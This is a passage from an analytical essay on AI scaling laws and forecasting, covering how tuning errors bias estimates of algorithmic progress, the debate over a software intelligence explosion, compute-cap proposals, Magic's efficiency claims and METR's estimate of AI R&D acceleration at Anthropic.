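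An error that changes with model size is much more serious, because the fitted range is short. Gundlach and colleagues fitted only points above 10^16 FLOP, and their largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by C = 6ND. Over that factor of ten, a drift of 1.5% in the LSTM's reducible loss, or about 0.05 nats, changes its exponent by 0.0065, which is a quarter of the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the modern Transformer's. In their sensitivity test, which held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, narrowing the gap by a quarter lowered the total gain to 485×, and widening it by a quarter raised the gain to 35,860×. The lower figure would apply if the large LSTMs were badly tuned, and the higher figure if the small ones were.

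Some checks support Gundlach and colleagues' result. The Transformer's exponent lies within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, and LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. Gundlach and colleagues also fixed a large tuning error in earlier LSTM recipes, which used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But other researchers have checked only the Transformer's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and say that "golden" hyperparameters might still narrow the gap.

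### Other measurements of progress

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes an earlier test by a University of Chicago team. The team added layer normalization, rotary position encodings and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, to a GPT-2-style model with 165 million parameters. The combined gain was about 3.5×. The team also estimated from published results that the Transformer itself gives a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale.

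The 3.5× figure is small, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, but the two results are not strictly comparable because FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. The experiment also used only one model size, so it could not measure how any gain changes with compute. The team classified methods as scale-dependent based mainly on the literature.

Better training data may matter more than either study suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data was worth 12.0× and the newer recipes 3.7×. They measured benchmark scores because losses on different datasets are hard to compare. Each recipe came with its own hyperparameters. If those were chosen for larger models, the test understates what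 the recipes can do at 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han also expect carefully selected data to help larger models less, because they have room to learn from lower-quality text too.

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter combines several kinds of evidence into a best guess of 10× a year for all software progress, including data and post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. It treats scale-dependence as part of the explanation but criticises Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. It also points out that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but a method that helps only with more compute cannot.

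### The dispute over a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software makes them better at improving it, with no new hardware. Many models of it depend on one parameter:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

At r = 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. The loop speeds up if r is above 1, and progress has diminishing returns if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

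Scale-dependent algorithms complicate the estimate. Researchers measured past efficiency gains while training budgets were growing, but in a software intelligence explosion the budget would stay about constant. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with a method that yields an efficiency gain of 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25 FLOP. A company that discovers the method at the smaller scale and then scales up will credit it with the 4× gain, though it would have seen only 1.1× if its compute had stayed constant.

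Davidson accepts that this makes an explosion less likely but argues that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure progress. In another invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods in 2026. The gain depends on the budget at which the company compares the methods:

| | At the 2026 budget | At the 2025 budget |
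|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match them | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3×, but the relevant figure when compute is fixed is 2.5×. The second gain is 24% smaller on a log scale, so r also falls by 24%. The correction is modest unless r is close to the threshold. For example, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9.

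The bias shrinks if companies measure progress every few months, as Davidson thinks they do. Suppose the company in the example makes four comparisons a year, its methods improve steadily, and compute grows by about a third between comparisons. The combined overstatement for the year then falls from a factor of 1.33 to about 1.07.

Frequent measurement removes the growth in a method's value after its discovery from the estimate, but it does not show whether researchers would have found the method without the extra compute. Some methods look useless in small experiments, where good tuning of the old method can hide a small gain from the new one. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and Tillman, discusses what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. If they cannot test methods at the scale where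 those methods help, r at fixed compute could be lower than even frequent measurements imply.

Tuning errors also affect the two calculations differently. To get 3.3×, the company must extrapolate the 2025 scaling curve to ten times the compute of its largest 2025 run. If the true loss exponent is 0.150 and the fitted one is off by 0.01 in either direction, the estimated gain could range from 2.9× to 3.9×. The comparison at the 2025 budget extends the curve only 2.5-fold, and the same error gives 2.4× to 2.7×. But for this comparison the company must retune the 2026 recipe for the smaller run, or the new methods will look worse than they are.

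All this matters less than uncertainty about the overall rate of progress. Raising the estimate from 3× a year, which several models of an intelligence explosion use, to Epoch AI's 10× would roughly double r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated a model of automated research and found an explosion in 49% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurred, more than all other parameters combined. Davidson wants AI companies to publish their measurements at both old and new budgets, since outsiders cannot make the comparison.

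### Why the effect could go either way, and what it means for compute caps

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, makes a case for each direction. Using the earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it did historically, but only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. If the future resembles the past, progress at fixed compute will be slower than most estimates suggest.

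But scale-dependence also makes the past a weaker guide to the future, because larger budgets may make new kinds of algorithm worth using. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP could then yield many improvements that do not exist at 10^27 FLOP, and past rates of discovery are of little help in estimating how many.

The notes also argue that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale-dependence by assigning mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2×. Two cited papers found that this gain grows with compute, although their estimates differ widely, with one at 7× for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× for 10^20 FLOP. For reinforcement learning, Forethought suspects that the gains depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

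These arguments affect proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap could match today's 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP runs after five years, so the proposal also restricts research on algorithms. If the compute needed instead halved every 13 months, the five-year gain would be about 25-fold rather than 243-fold, so a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But the 13-month figure is a shaky basis for policy because it comes from a much smaller compute budget and mostly reflects the single change from LSTMs to Transformers.

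The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow, looks harder. A plan called *AI 2040* takes this approach and would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that large budgets make scale-dependent methods hard to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a bad implementation might then beat an LSTM by 100×, and researchers would notice the gain without careful tuning.

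### From a mistuned pilot to a wrong date

A forecast based on pilot runs inherits the slope errors of a fixed recipe. With a known loss floor, it is too optimistic if the recipe suits the largest pilots and too pessimistic if it suits the smallest. In the invented example of a frozen recipe, the target was 10^23 FLOP. The tuned frontier takes 2.8 times that compute to reach the loss predicted from pilots tuned at the top of the range. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, it reaches that loss about nine months later than forecast. It reaches the loss predicted from pilots tuned at the bottom with only a ninth of the target compute, about 19 months earlier than forecast. These dates assume that methods stay the same, and faster progress in software would shorten both errors.

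### From loss to tasks

Most people care about what a model can do, and loss predicts this better for some tasks than for others. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. As models grow, performance stays flat and then jumps on some tasks, gets worse on others, and falls before rising on a few.

Forecasters often predict loss from compute, then task performance from loss. Some evidence supports the second step. Lourie and colleagues describe work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same pretraining loss had the same capabilities, even when they differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. This held only if the models shared pretraining data. A tuning error therefore changes a model's loss and capability without changing the relationship between them, which does change with the pretraining data. Training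 after pretraining can also improve a model's task performance without changing its pretraining loss.

The resulting error in predicted accuracy depends on where the model falls on the task's accuracy curve. Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test rises from 25% to 100% along an S-shaped curve as loss falls, with most of the rise spread over 0.2 nats. A loss forecast of 0.360 instead of 0.398 is too low by 0.038 nats. Near the middle of the curve, this would lead to a predicted accuracy of 76% for a model that will score 62.5%. For a model still near 26%, the prediction would be off by less than two points, so the test score would not reveal the error in the loss forecast.

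### A forecast from a company's own runs

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) contains a current forecast of this kind. Magic, a company that builds coding models, fitted a scaling law to runs labelled from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP and projected it beyond the largest. It measured loss in bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. Magic then calculated how much less compute its recipe needs to match the loss of other companies' openly available models:

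| Model matched | Private code | Research papers | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29× | 24× | 72× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Kimi K2 | 31× | 41× | 58× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

Every figure is above 10×, but the compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra look equally inefficient on code, but their multipliers differ more than eightfold on maths. The most likely reason is a difference in training data, since a more efficient optimizer or architecture should help on all three tests.

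The developers of the other models may also have used extra compute on purpose. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained at 100 times the best ratio needs about five times as much compute to reach the same loss. If Magic's runs were closer to the best ratio, part of its advantage comes from how it split compute between parameters and tokens.

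Magic estimates that matching its largest model would cost over $100 million with DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe, compared with about $4 million with Magic's. This is roughly what a constant gain of 48× would imply. But the gain could grow or shrink with scale, and the slope of DeepSeek's scaling law is hard to estimate from a few finished models.

The projection of Magic's own curve is also uncertain. On all three tests, loss fell less than half as much between the third and fourth runs as between the second and third. If loss follows a power law with a floor, equal steps in compute should produce improvements that shrink by the same factor each time. On code the improvements were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008 bits per byte, so the last is much smaller than that pattern predicts. The steps in compute may have been uneven, which could explain this. Magic describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro with about half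 of GPT-3's compute, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which suggests that the compute labels are approximate. The recipe may also suit the largest run less well than the smaller ones, or the true curve may be bending. Retuning the largest run, or one a few times smaller, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### A forecast from released systems

Other forecasters fit a trend to the scores of finished models. Tuning affects this method differently because developers have strong reasons to tune each major model for its own compute budget. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on a recipe working at thousands of times the compute its developer chose it for. The scores also measure capability directly, so this method doesn't need a curve that relates loss to task performance.

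Extrapolating the past trend in frontier capability counts every improvement as continuing progress, including corrections that can happen only once. At 2023 budgets, switching from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, or about 11 months of growth at 4.1-fold a year. A forecast from a trend fitted across that switch would be accurate only if similar corrections continued. It would also fail to account for a slowdown in compute growth, because the trend does not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

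METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied the evidence for one recent forecast. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

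With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Because the estimate is a ratio of two slopes, understating Anthropic's earlier rate of progress by about a quarter would be enough to turn 1.4 into 1.9. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

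Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date by naive extrapolation but says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

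Compounding magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If the pace multiplied by 1.9 again over the next year, it would reach 3.6 times the original rate, whereas a multiplier of 1.4 in both periods would bring it to only 2.0 times. The extrapolation also assumes that the causes of the acceleration will continue. AI agents that run better hyperparameter searches could account for some of the acceleration, but the gains from better searches run out as recipes approach the tuned frontier.

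Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by the models' index scores. The index-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of about five doublings. A constant ratio would push forecast dates back without changing the growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the benchmark trend predicted. This suggests that the trend overstates the growth rate for real work as well as the level, although four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate.
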